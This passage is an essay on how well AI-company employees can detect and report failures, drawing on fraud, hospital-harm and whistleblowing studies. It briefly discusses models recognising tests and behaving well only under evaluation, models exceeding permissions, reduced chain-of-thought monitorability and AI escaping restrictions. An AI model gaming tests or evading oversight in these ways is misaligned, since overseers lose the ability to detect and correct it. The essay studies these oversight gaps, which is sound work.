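# Which AI failures employees can detect and report

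## What it takes for an employee to bring a failure to light

A whistleblower in the AI industry is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser who has access to an AI company's non-public information and reports wrongdoing or danger there. They may report internally, to a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board, or externally, to a regulator, a legislator, an outside evaluator or the press. Either way, the report has to go to someone who could act on it. Much of the interest in AI whistleblowing rests on the claim that insiders are better placed than anyone else to warn of danger from advanced AI.

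The best-known statement of that claim is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published by thirteen people on 4 June 2024. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak obligations to tell governments. As long as governments do not oversee these companies effectively, the signatories argued, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". Eleven of the thirteen worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, but all four who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

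The signatories wanted four commitments from the companies. A company would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by blocking money the employee had already earned. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. It would let staff voice concerns openly, so long as they protected trade secrets. And it would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed, though the signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed.

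OpenAI answered that it already had channels for raising concerns. Its spokesperson, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, listed an anonymous hotline, a Safety and Security Committee, office hours with leaders and question sessions with the board, and added that confidentiality kept the technology from malicious actors. The argument was therefore about whether employees could speak, with little discussion of whether they would notice a given danger. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, went further, writing in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". That may be true of some risks and false of others, and much depends on where in the company an employee works.

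### Who sees what inside an AI company

Outsiders see little of what AI developers do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names five areas where developers are opaque: data acquisition, risk management, model security, testing before release, and the models' effects after release. It draws on a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers for openness. They averaged 32% on where training data came from, 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on effects after release.

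Each employee can see only part of these areas. The division of labour below is typical, but it varies between companies, and in a small one the same person may do several of these jobs. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, usually run before its release. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously in order to find its faults.

| Group | What they see | What they often miss |
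|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | The data, the training runs, changes in behaviour from one version to the next | How customers use the finished model |
| Evaluators and red-teamers | Test results, strange or dangerous behaviour, how many days the schedule leaves for testing | What the leadership did with the results |
| Security engineers | Access logs, break-ins, ways to steal a model | Whether the model is itself dangerous |
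| Staff who review user conversations | Misuse, users in distress, faults that recur after release | Models that the company has not released |
| Lawyers | Contracts, complaints, letters to and from regulators | The technical meaning of a test result |
| Executives | Deadlines, budgets, rivals' plans, board discussions | Whatever the summaries leave out |
| Contractors | One narrow task, such as rating answers or a short spell of testing | Nearly everything around that task |

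The careers of the three dismissed researchers show that noticing a failure can take specialised work. According to Korbak and colleagues, Balesni was one of the first people to notice that models had begun to recognise when they were being tested. Korbak investigated why a newer class of models had become harder to monitor through the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers, and which people or software can read. Both pieces of work matter for spotting misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims, or using means, that its developers did not intend. A lawyer or security engineer at the same company would have had little reason to come across either.

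The case for relying on insiders is strongest for internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it ever releases that model. Internal deployment has no customers to complain and no outside researchers to probe the system. If the system misbehaves and the effects stay inside the company, the only people who can see it are employees.

Some AI companies have begun to add embedded evaluators as witnesses alongside employees. These evaluators come from outside organisations and have employee-like access inside a company to assess its safety. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially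 sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does itself. In saying so, the company acknowledged the gap between what insiders and outsiders know that the 2024 signatories described.

### From a trace to a response

Research on whistleblowing has long treated it as a process. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) models the decisions of people who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing and the reactions of those in authority. For technical failures, it helps to start earlier, because employees may not see a failure or recognise it as a problem. The detection chain has five steps: the failure leaves a trace, someone sees the trace, that person recognises it as a problem, they report it, and the recipient acts.

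Suppose a restaurant's cold store breaks down for three hours one night and then recovers. The thermometer will show this the next morning only if it records past temperatures. A cook then has to check the record and realise that the chicken is no longer safe, rather than assume that the sensor is faulty again. She has to tell the manager, knowing that the restaurant will lose its lunch trade, and the manager has to throw the chicken away. If any of these steps is missed, customers will eat the unsafe chicken.

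The chance that a failure surfaces through an insider is the product of five conditional probabilities:

P(surfaces) = P(trace) × P(sees | trace) × P(recognises | sees) × P(reports | recognises) × P(acts | reports)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each term is the chance of one step if all the earlier ones have happened. Even if every step has an 80% chance, the chance that a failure comes to light is only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Because no term can exceed 1, the product can't exceed its smallest term. For example, if only one failure in twenty leaves a trace, at most one in twenty will come to light, however brave or legally protected employees are.

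An example with invented numbers shows the limits of policies that only make employees more willing to report. Suppose that a failure leaves a trace 90% of the time, someone sees the trace 90% of the time, that person recognises the problem 20% of the time, an employee who recognises it reports it 50% of the time, and the recipient acts on 90% of reports. The product of these rates is the chance that the failure surfaces, about 7%. If every employee were willing to report, that chance would double to about 15%, and 85% of such failures would still stay hidden. If the product stays near zero even with perfect willingness and full protection, there is a structural gap, meaning that insider reporting would miss this kind of failure however much it was encouraged.

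Famous whistleblowers are a poor guide to where efforts to expose a failure break down, because theirs succeeded. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, and they warn that it contains only successes. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, as one would expect if people who only partly understood what they saw never made it onto such lists.

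The sample is more useful on the last step. First reports split evenly between recipients inside and outside the organisation, while at least 83% of final reports went outside. Whistleblowers seem to have kept reporting until they found someone who would act. In at least 40% of cases, they had to overcome doubt that anyone would.

Expertise appears to help employees report failures as well as recognise them. A survey by Miceli and her team, summarised in The Psychologist, found that people were more likely to act when the problem was in their own field. A finance expert had leverage over budget irregularities that might not extend to a complaint about age discrimination. By the same logic, a security engineer who finds a worrying evaluation result may leave it to the evaluators.

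Employees also need to know where to take a concern, since a hotline can't help with the fourth step if they have never heard of it. *AI Companies*, a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) to make firms publish their whistleblowing policies, draws on interviews with current and former staff and contractors, a large share of whom did not know of or understand their company's internal reporting system. This finding is suggestive at best, because people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may well be more distrustful than their colleagues.

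### Why fifty witnesses are not fifty chances

All of this follows a single witness, and large AI companies employ thousands of people. Surely somebody will speak?

Suppose a failure has left a trace, and each person who sees it independently has a 10% chance of reporting it effectively, which means recognising the problem, reporting it and getting a response. The chance that five witnesses all fail is 0.9⁵, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With fifty witnesses, that chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or over 99%, even though each of them will probably fail.

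The calculation holds only if each employee's chance of reporting is independent of the others'. If fifty engineers share an idea of what is normal, they may all misjudge the same warning sign. Suppose the whole team sees a certain kind of sign as routine four times out of five, and nobody reports it. The other time, they all see it as wrong, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it effectively. Each engineer still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the fifty reports effectively is now only 20%, and hiring fifty more would not raise it.

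Colleagues read the same dashboards, so an omission in one misleads everybody. They often answer to the same manager, and if that manager has decided that a problem is minor, ten internal reports may have no more effect than one. A company can also divide information so that few people know enough to worry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how to check compliance with rules on AI development, raises the possibility that with enough compartmentalisation and loyalty, every accomplice to a violation would lie.

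People also judge a situation by how others react to it. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* explains that pluralistic ignorance occurs when individuals wrongly read other people's inaction as a sign that no help is needed. An engineer who sees an odd result while nine colleagues carry on working has some reason to think it harmless, and each of those colleagues has the same reason.

Employees can be less willing to report a problem when they think their colleagues also know about it. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) tested this in three studies, described in Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019): a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and two experiments, one with 163 students and one with 440 working adults. In each study, the more widely people thought a problem was known, the less willing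 they were to raise it. The result held after the researchers allowed for whether participants felt safe and whether they expected speaking up to help, so protection from retaliation would not be enough to remove the effect.

Hussain and colleagues expected employees to be most likely to stay silent where they get on well with managers, because each can assume that somebody else will mention the problem. Office hours and board question sessions may also discourage reporting in this way, although nobody in these studies was deciding whether to report a catastrophic risk.

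*Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (Choo, Grimm and colleagues, 2019) measured how a second witness affects disclosure in a laboratory game. One player divided a pot of money, and only some of the others, the insiders, knew how large it was. When the pot was large, an insider gained nothing by revealing its size. Close to 60% of insiders revealed it when no one else could, but only 20% did when a second insider could also speak. If the two decide separately, the chance that at least one of them speaks is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, which is lower than with a single insider. When the pot was small and insiders gained from honesty, the drop disappeared. The stakes in the game were far smaller than a career at an AI company, but the result shows that adding a witness can make disclosure less likely.

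Employees influence each other's decisions to report, which sometimes helps bring a failure to light. Once a few people speak up, others find it easier to join them, and a group letter spreads the risk among its signers.

### Four things an insider may report

How well reporting works also depends on the kind of failure. The simplest case is a broken rule, such as when a company releases a model without the tests its own safety policy requires. An employee can recognize the breach fairly easily by comparing the company's conduct with the policy, and whoever receives the report can make the same comparison. But the recipient may lack the power to act because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a breach of company policy may not break any law.

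A hidden fact is something the company knows but has kept from people who would want to know it, such as a break-in or a bad test result. An employee needs access more than expertise to report one. The confidentiality agreements that the 2024 signatories complained about also directly restrict such reports.

A condition can be dangerous even if nobody has broken a rule or kept a secret. Korbak and colleagues warned that advanced models were becoming harder to monitor, and reported that a colleague at OpenAI had already publicly called the trend negative. In such cases, the difficulty is judging how serious the danger is and what to do about it. The recipient of a report may know every fact the reporter knows and honestly disagree about how much it matters, or may agree and do nothing because a competitor would not stop either.

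Employees may also judge the whole enterprise unsafe, as many did in 2026. In February several safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In July a thousand workers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an open letter to the US government (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They wanted slower AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hours earlier, a vice-president of research at OpenAI had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast and said he was not sure (Slashdot, 2026, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*).

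Warnings of this last kind are easy to publicize because they require no confidential documents and hundreds of people can sign the same one. But they don't identify a particular act for a regulator to investigate, and outsiders have to guess how much of the alarm comes from what the signatories have seen at work and how much from publicly available arguments.

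## Who uncovers corporate fraud

Researchers have more careful counts of who uncovers corporate fraud than of who uncovers most other hidden wrongdoing. AI companies are too few and too young for a similar count, so fraud is a sensible place to start when judging how much their employees are likely to reveal. Fraud is probably easier for employees to detect than many AI failures, which lack several features that help staff notice fraud.

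### Who exposed 216 alleged frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to identify who first exposed each known fraud at a large American company between 1996 and 2004. They searched shareholder lawsuits, because US law firms look for grounds to sue when a share price drops sharply, so a fraud big enough to move the price is unlikely to come out without a suit. A Stanford database held 2,171 such suits from those years, of which 501 involved US companies with at least $750 million in assets. The researchers excluded cases that judges had dismissed, that settled for less than $3 million, or in which someone other than the company's management was to blame. They also removed 14 cases in which the company could not have known the bad news when it made the optimistic statements that shareholders sued over. This left 216 cases, including Enron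 and WorldCom.

The companies in these cases were accused of misleading investors, some by misstating their accounts and others by withholding information that investors would have wanted. The pharmacy chain CVS allegedly promoted its expansion plans without disclosing that a national shortage of pharmacists was forcing it to scale them back. The cases remain allegations because they settled before a verdict, and Dyck and colleagues could not distinguish deliberate deceit from gross negligence.

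For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to work out who had started the process that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press later called the whistleblower. Sherron Watkins became famous for warning about Enron, but the researchers credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which had raised doubts about the company's accounting months earlier. A law student and at least one of the researchers classified each case separately, and the researchers repeated the classification a year later. Share prices fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the date they had chosen, which suggests they had usually found the right moment.

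Two of the researchers' rules affect how many cases they credited to employees. They credited a newspaper only if its story attributed the information to nobody else, not even an anonymous source. But they could not rule out a secret tip from inside the company, so some cases credited to the media may belong to employees. They also credited a case to short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall, if bets against the company had risen far above their usual level in the three months before the exposure. They used this indirect test because short sellers rarely want to reveal themselves as the source of bad news.

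In 64 of the 216 cases, the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. In the other 152, someone else revealed it.

| Who exposed the fraud first | Cases | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | 21 | 13.8% |
| News media | 20 | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% |
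| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator | 10 | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% |

Employees exposed one in six of the frauds that companies did not reveal themselves, more than any other group and as many as auditors and the SEC combined. Counting the frauds that companies did reveal, employees exposed 26 of 216, or 12%.

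Some accounts give employees 19% rather than 17%. The higher figure comes from an earlier version of the study with the same title, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), and two changes seem to explain the difference. The sample shrank from 230 cases to 216, and the researchers attributed 17 cases to short sellers instead of 8. None of the 17 came from employees, whose count stayed at 26. But ten of them had previously counted as cases that the company revealed itself, so the number of outside exposures rose from 142 to 152, and the employees' share of these fell from 18.3% to 17.1%.

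Employees top the table even though most of them have little to gain from exposing a fraud. Dyck and colleagues attribute this ranking to access. Employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while a short seller or an SEC investigator has to look for it. At the electricity company Northeast Utilities, for example, an employee discovered misconduct by management while trying to maintain operational safety standards. Dyck and colleagues estimate that inside information raises a party's chance of being the one to expose a fraud by about 15 percentage points.

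This advantage seems to fade in the biggest cases. When the researchers weighted each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, the effect of access was no longer statistically significant, and the media's share rose from 13% to 24%. Outsiders will investigate when enough is at stake, but these outsiders had material to examine because listed companies publish their accounts. An AI company usually publishes far less about a model that it uses only in-house.

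### What rewards and protections change

Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. Many said they would not expose a fraud again.

Some whistleblowers could hope for compensation. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf, in what is called a *qui tam* suit, and keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. These suits are most useful in industries that sell a lot to the government, and healthcare is the main example. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in all other industries.

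Dyck and colleagues tested three possible explanations for that gap other than money. The first was that rewards attract baseless accusations, but the share of suits that judges dismissed or that settled for under $3 million was lower in healthcare than elsewhere. The second was that people in closely regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing, but employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud. The third was that healthcare companies have fewer layers of management, so more of the staff can see what executives do. Employees did expose fewer frauds in industries with taller hierarchies, but the difference between healthcare and other industries remained after the researchers allowed for this.

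This is good evidence that rewards matter, but it rests on few cases. Going by the percentages, employees exposed about 7 of 17 healthcare frauds and 19 of 135 others. If someone else had exposed three of those seven, the healthcare share would have dropped from 41% to 24%. Healthcare fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to spot, since a bill for a treatment that nobody gave is hard to mistake for a legitimate one. The result held after controlling for various characteristics of the fraud, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

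A 2023 review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, also concluded that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, although the evidence conflicts on whether money weakens their moral reasons for reporting.

The evidence for legal protection is weaker. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed US companies to set up confidential channels for complaints about accounting, and gave employees who used them more protection against dismissal. Afterwards, the share of frauds exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection is worth little to employees whose colleagues shun them for speaking up, and nothing if the fraud bankrupts the company. But the share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which left a smaller share for everyone else. Among frauds that auditors did not expose, the employees' share fell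 only slightly, from about 19% to about 17%. These figures don't show that the law helped, or that employees became more reluctant to report fraud.

Applying the same reward system to AI would require a source of funding. Whistleblowers receive a percentage of a penalty, and a company that breaks its own safety policy may not owe one. Where there are fines, the reward also has to be large enough to outweigh what the employee could lose. Beri and Baker note that the SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of a sanction, and suggest that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share unless the sanctions are very high, because they could be giving up unusually lucrative careers.

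A reward mainly affects the fourth step of the detection chain, the decision to report. It might also give an employee a reason to look harder at something odd, but it can't help them detect a failure that left no trace.

### Where the 40% figure comes from

The often-repeated claim that whistleblowers uncover about 40% of fraud comes from a different kind of study, about a different kind of fraud. Every two years, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about cases they have investigated. *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

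Occupational fraud means using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. Ninety percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, and 45% involved corruption, such as taking bribes. Only 6% involved false financial statements, the category closest to the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. The shares add up to more than 100% because one scheme can fall into several categories. The median loss was $104,000.

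The employer is therefore normally the victim in the ACFE cases. A warehouse worker who reports a colleague for stealing helps management, whereas an accountant at Enron would have been accusing management. Employees of AI companies may be in either position. Reporting a colleague who copied secret files is like the warehouse case, while reporting that the chief executive skipped a safety test is closer to the Enron case.

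Tips exposed 43% of the ACFE frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employee tips therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds (0.43 × 0.55).

The claim about 40% comes from using the figure for all tips as if every tipster were an employee. The mistake is easy to make because ACFE introduces its figures on tips with the line "Whistleblowers are still our best detection method." The correct figure could be somewhat above 24%, because 14% of tips were anonymous and some of those presumably came from employees. If all the anonymous tips came from employees, and none was already counted in the 55%, employees' tips would have uncovered about 30% of the frauds.

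The difference matters for AI because no customer can stand in for an employee when a company uses a model only in-house.

ACFE also compared organisations with and without a formal reporting channel such as a hotline. The median fraud lasted 11 months and cost $100,000 in organisations with a channel, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in those without. Organisations that set up a hotline probably take other precautions too, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference. Automated monitoring caught the median fraud after seven months, while frauds revealed by a tip had typically lasted twelve. However, monitoring only finds what it was designed to look for, and the frauds it catches may be easier to detect.

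### Counting the frauds that nobody found

Both studies contain only frauds that came to light. If employees exposed 24% of known frauds, they exposed a smaller share of all frauds, and the size of the difference depends on how many frauds were never found. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that the study of US companies also misses frauds that a company caught so early that the public never heard of them. An employee who told the finance director about a false entry, and saw it corrected the same week, would not appear in that study.

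Dyck, Morse and Zingales later used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud goes undiscovered (*How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, 2023). About a fifth of large listed US companies were Andersen clients in 2001. When Enron's fraud came out late that year, all of them fell under suspicion and had to find a new auditor. The new auditors, journalists, short sellers and the companies' own boards all had good reason to examine the old accounts closely. If this scrutiny exposed more old frauds at Andersen's former clients than at other companies, the difference would indicate how many frauds normally stay hidden.

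Suppose that 6 in every 100 former Andersen clients turned out to have been committing fraud before the scandal, and only 2 in every 100 other companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, and if the scrutiny found every fraud at the former Andersen clients, then 6 in 100 was the true rate for both groups. Ordinary detection had found 2 of the 6, or a third. In general:

share detected in normal times = rate of fraud found at other companies ÷ rate of fraud found at former Andersen clients

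The researchers estimated from the real figures that 33% of frauds were discovered, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%, which means roughly two in three went undiscovered. They also estimated that one in ten large listed companies was committing securities fraud in an average year.

One of the method's two assumptions is that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients. Enron makes this easy to doubt, but when the researchers compared the two groups from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients did not look significantly worse on any of eight measures, including later corrections to accounts and statistical warning signs of manipulation.

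The other assumption is that the scrutiny found every fraud, which can't be quite right. If it found only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, ordinary detection would have caught about 26% rather than 33%. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit. The estimate also varies with the definition of fraud, from 29% for frauds that auditors exposed to 52% for cases that led to SEC enforcement. It was 47% for securities fraud in general, the category closest to the 216 cases. The researchers trust that figure less because new auditors have no role in finding offences such as price fixing, so more of these may have gone undetected even at former Andersen clients.

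### What silence tells an outsider

The more often employees expose wrongdoing when it occurs, the more reassured a regulator or journalist can be by hearing nothing from a company's staff.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company is hiding something serious. Let *e* be the chance that employees would have exposed it by now, and assume that they never raise a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the chance of wrongdoing given that nobody has spoken is:

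P(wrongdoing | silence) = 0.2 × (1 − e) / (0.2 × (1 − e) + 0.8)

If employees expose 24% of cases, their silence lowers the chance of wrongdoing from 20% to about 16% (0.152 / 0.952). But 24% is the employees' share of detected frauds. If only a third of frauds are detected, employees expose about 8% of all frauds, and their silence lowers the chance of wrongdoing only to about 19%.

The calculation is an illustration and mixes two datasets that do not belong together. The 24% comes from worldwide cases, mostly theft by staff, while the estimate that a third of frauds come to light concerns securities fraud at large American companies around 2001. Silence is still weak evidence if both figures come from American securities fraud. Employees exposed 12% of the 216 cases, and a third of 12% is 4%, so the chance of wrongdoing again falls only to about 19%.

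By the same formula, employees would have to expose 56% of all wrongdoing for their silence to lower the risk from 20% to 10%, and 79% for it to lower the risk to 5%. The fraud figures show no rate close to these.

An employee who describes a specific fraud and supplies documents can turn an outsider's mild suspicion into near certainty, but not every report is this useful. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. Some useful tips earn no award, and awards can come years after the tip, but regulators still have to sort through many reports to find the useful ones.

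### Thirty people who did speak

Large counts of fraud cases include little about the people who exposed them. Beri and Baker's dataset, published in March 2026, covers only 30 whistleblowers but records dozens of details about each. Fraud was the most common type of wrongdoing, at 23% of cases, followed by safety violations at 20%. The remaining cases involved many other kinds of wrongdoing. More cases came from the intelligence services than from any other industry.

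At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four in five of those were mid-level employees or executives. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, was one of the outsiders. Nearly all the whistleblowers understood the general nature of the wrongdoing, and at least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering it.

In 80% of the cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. In cases with a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. Staff therefore had a long time to notice something, doubt themselves, check again and decide what to do.

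At least 57% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unfair dismissal. The share rises to 67% if all the cases with missing information are counted as retaliation. Four people received death threats. Only four whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

Beri and Baker acknowledge their sample's limits. It contains only successes, and nearly three-quarters of the cases are American. It also favours famous cases, which probably explains why so few of the whistleblowers were anonymous. With 30 cases, each one changes a percentage by more than three points.

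Such a sample describes the conditions under which some insiders have exposed wrongdoing, but it can't show what share of employees who notice wrongdoing report it. These insiders worked at the company and understood what was happening, and the wrongdoing lasted for years. An AI failure that lasts only a few hours, and that only a few specialists partly understand, would be unlike almost every case in the dataset.

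### What makes fraud easy for staff to see

Dyck and colleagues argue that few, if any, frauds can go ahead without several employees knowing, and often helping. Anyone who helps could also report the fraud, and some have strong reasons to. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had been complicit in the wrongdoing. A wish to avoid legal liability seems to have played a part in about a third of the cases where Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name.

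An AI company that hides a bad test result creates witnesses, as corporate fraud does, because somebody has to decide to hide it and somebody else has to leave it out of the report. But a model can learn to behave well in tests and differently in use without anyone at the company intending it, and then there is no accomplice who might come forward.

Fraud also leaves records, partly because companies have to account for their money and hiding a theft takes paperwork. Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39% of the ACFE cases and made no attempt to hide the fraud in only 11%. A clerk who finds an invoice with no matching delivery has something to show an auditor. AI companies keep some records, such as who opened a file or approved a release. A model's inner workings are harder to use as evidence, because even a specialist may not be able to tell from them what the model intended.

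Most frauds have to continue, because a company that inflates its profits one year has to explain the missing money the next. This gives staff many chances to notice, but they may need a long time. In the American study, the frauds that employees exposed had run for a median of 1.4 years, compared with about nine months for those that stock analysts exposed. Staff at an AI company that cuts its safety tests short before every release likewise have repeated chances to notice. But if an AI system causes serious damage the first time it escapes its restrictions, a later warning can't prevent that damage.

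Fraud usually breaks a clear rule. A payroll officer who finds a salary going to a person who does not exist can report it without working out how much harm it does. Safety researchers often lack such a rule, so they may have to argue that a test was too easy, or that a 2% failure rate is too high for a particular model, and a competent colleague can disagree.

The table below gives a rough judgement of how some AI failures compare with fraud on these four features.

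| AI failure | Does somebody intend it? | Is there a record? | Does it repeat? | Is there a clear rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without promised tests | Usually | Test plans and approvals | Often, at each release | Yes, if the promise was specific |
| Misreporting a test result | Yes | The result and the published claim | Until somebody corrects it | Yes |
| Concealing a break-in | Yes | Access logs and messages | The concealment continues | Depends on the law |
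| A model exceeding its permissions | Not necessarily | Only if the logs capture it | Perhaps not | Often, in the permissions |
| A model behaving well only under test | No | The test results look good | Perhaps, but unseen | Hard to apply |
| A product slowly harming its users | Not necessarily | Scattered across many conversations | Yes | Rarely |

The fraud figures are a reasonable guide to the first three rows. They are probably too optimistic for the last three, where staff would notice fewer signs of a problem and have more room to dispute what they meant. Even in the first three, employees who see a problem may not report it, since employees in other industries have watched harm happen and said nothing.

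A technical failure can also lead to fraud if the company misleads investors about it. Dyck and colleagues report that in 35% of the frauds in their earlier study, the company had failed to tell investors about some other breach of the law. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on illegal price fixing. If an AI company falsely told investors that it had fixed a security hole, a lawyer could recognise the false statement by comparing it with an internal email, even without understanding the security hole.

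Companies and lawmakers can give other AI failures some of the features that make fraud visible. If a company commits in writing to run a named test before every release and signs a copy of the result, staff have a rule and a record to check against it. These measures wouldn't help staff notice a model that passed only because it recognised the test.

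## Hospital errors and diesel emissions: harm that staff see and do not report

Many AI failures look more like accidents or rigged tests than like theft. An accident may have no culprit, and the people who see it may not think of it as something to report. The only people who understand a rigged test may be the ones who rigged it. Hospitals offer good evidence on accidents, because investigators can use patients' records to count the harm that staff never reported. The best-documented rigged test is probably Volkswagen's, since the company admitted in a plea agreement that its employees had cheated on diesel emissions for more than nine years.

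### Harm in the records but not in the reports

About a million patients on Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, left hospital in October 2008. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) examined a random sample of 780 of them. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then studied 420 cases closely. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The harm ranged from death to temporary injuries that needed treatment.

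Investigators for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) asked hospitals whether their incident-reporting systems contained specific events that had harmed patients. All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system, and the systems had captured 40 of the 293 events covered by their answers, or 14%. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included a death from septic shock and four deaths from bleeding in patients who had received blood-thinning drugs.

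Staff must have seen signs of much of this harm, since the doctors found the evidence in records staff had written. The detection chain mostly failed at the third step, recognition. Hospital administrators told the investigators that staff had probably not thought of 62% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported, but they had not reported these.

The administrators' reasons for the 62% included that nobody had made a noticeable mistake (12% of all events), that the harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%), that the event had done little harm (11%), and that it happened so often that staff had grown used to it (8%). Staff reported only one of the 17 events linked to catheters, a common cause of infection, but they reported every fall. Hospitals work hard to prevent falls, and a fall happens at a particular moment, while a blood clot can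 develop over days.

Staff failed to see the symptoms in only 5% of events, because they appeared after the patient had gone home. A nurse who notes a fever and treats the infection has seen the harm, but fails to recognise it as something to report. Better monitoring would help with the patients who had gone home, but would do little for the nurse, who needs to know that the infection should be reported.

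If staff had reported every event of the types they usually reported, the share of events captured would have risen from 14% to 38%. That is roughly the most that more time, courage or legal protection could have achieved without changing what staff thought they should report. Administrators suspected that staff had left these events unreported because they were busy or assumed a colleague would report them, as in the experiments on the voice bystander effect.

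These explanations are administrators' guesses, made about two years after the events, about what their staff were thinking. Administrators may also be more comfortable saying that staff were confused than that they were afraid. But there is other evidence of confusion. Administrators at the 34 hospitals where staff had reported an event said they wanted to hear about any harm, yet none of these hospitals had a list of events that staff had to report. The inspector general recommended that federal health agencies create one. The 14% figure may be too low, because the hospitals may not have handed over every report.

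Reports did not always lead to much. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 reported events and changed a policy after five.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of 266 harm events and captured 35%, and investigators could not classify the remaining 16%. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, often because their hospital defined harm narrowly. Hospitals were again no more likely to capture serious events than temporary ones.

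The rise from 14% to 35% seems to have come largely from hospitals looking for harm themselves. The later study also counted events that hospitals caught through surveillance, and most of the captured events came to light through a review of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). The rise therefore does not show that staff became much better at reporting. Of the 94 captured events, rules required hospitals to report 15 to federal or state authorities, but they reported only five.

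### Three methods, one set of patients

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared staff reports with two other ways of finding harm, using 795 records of adults who had stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so their staff should have been unusually good at reporting.

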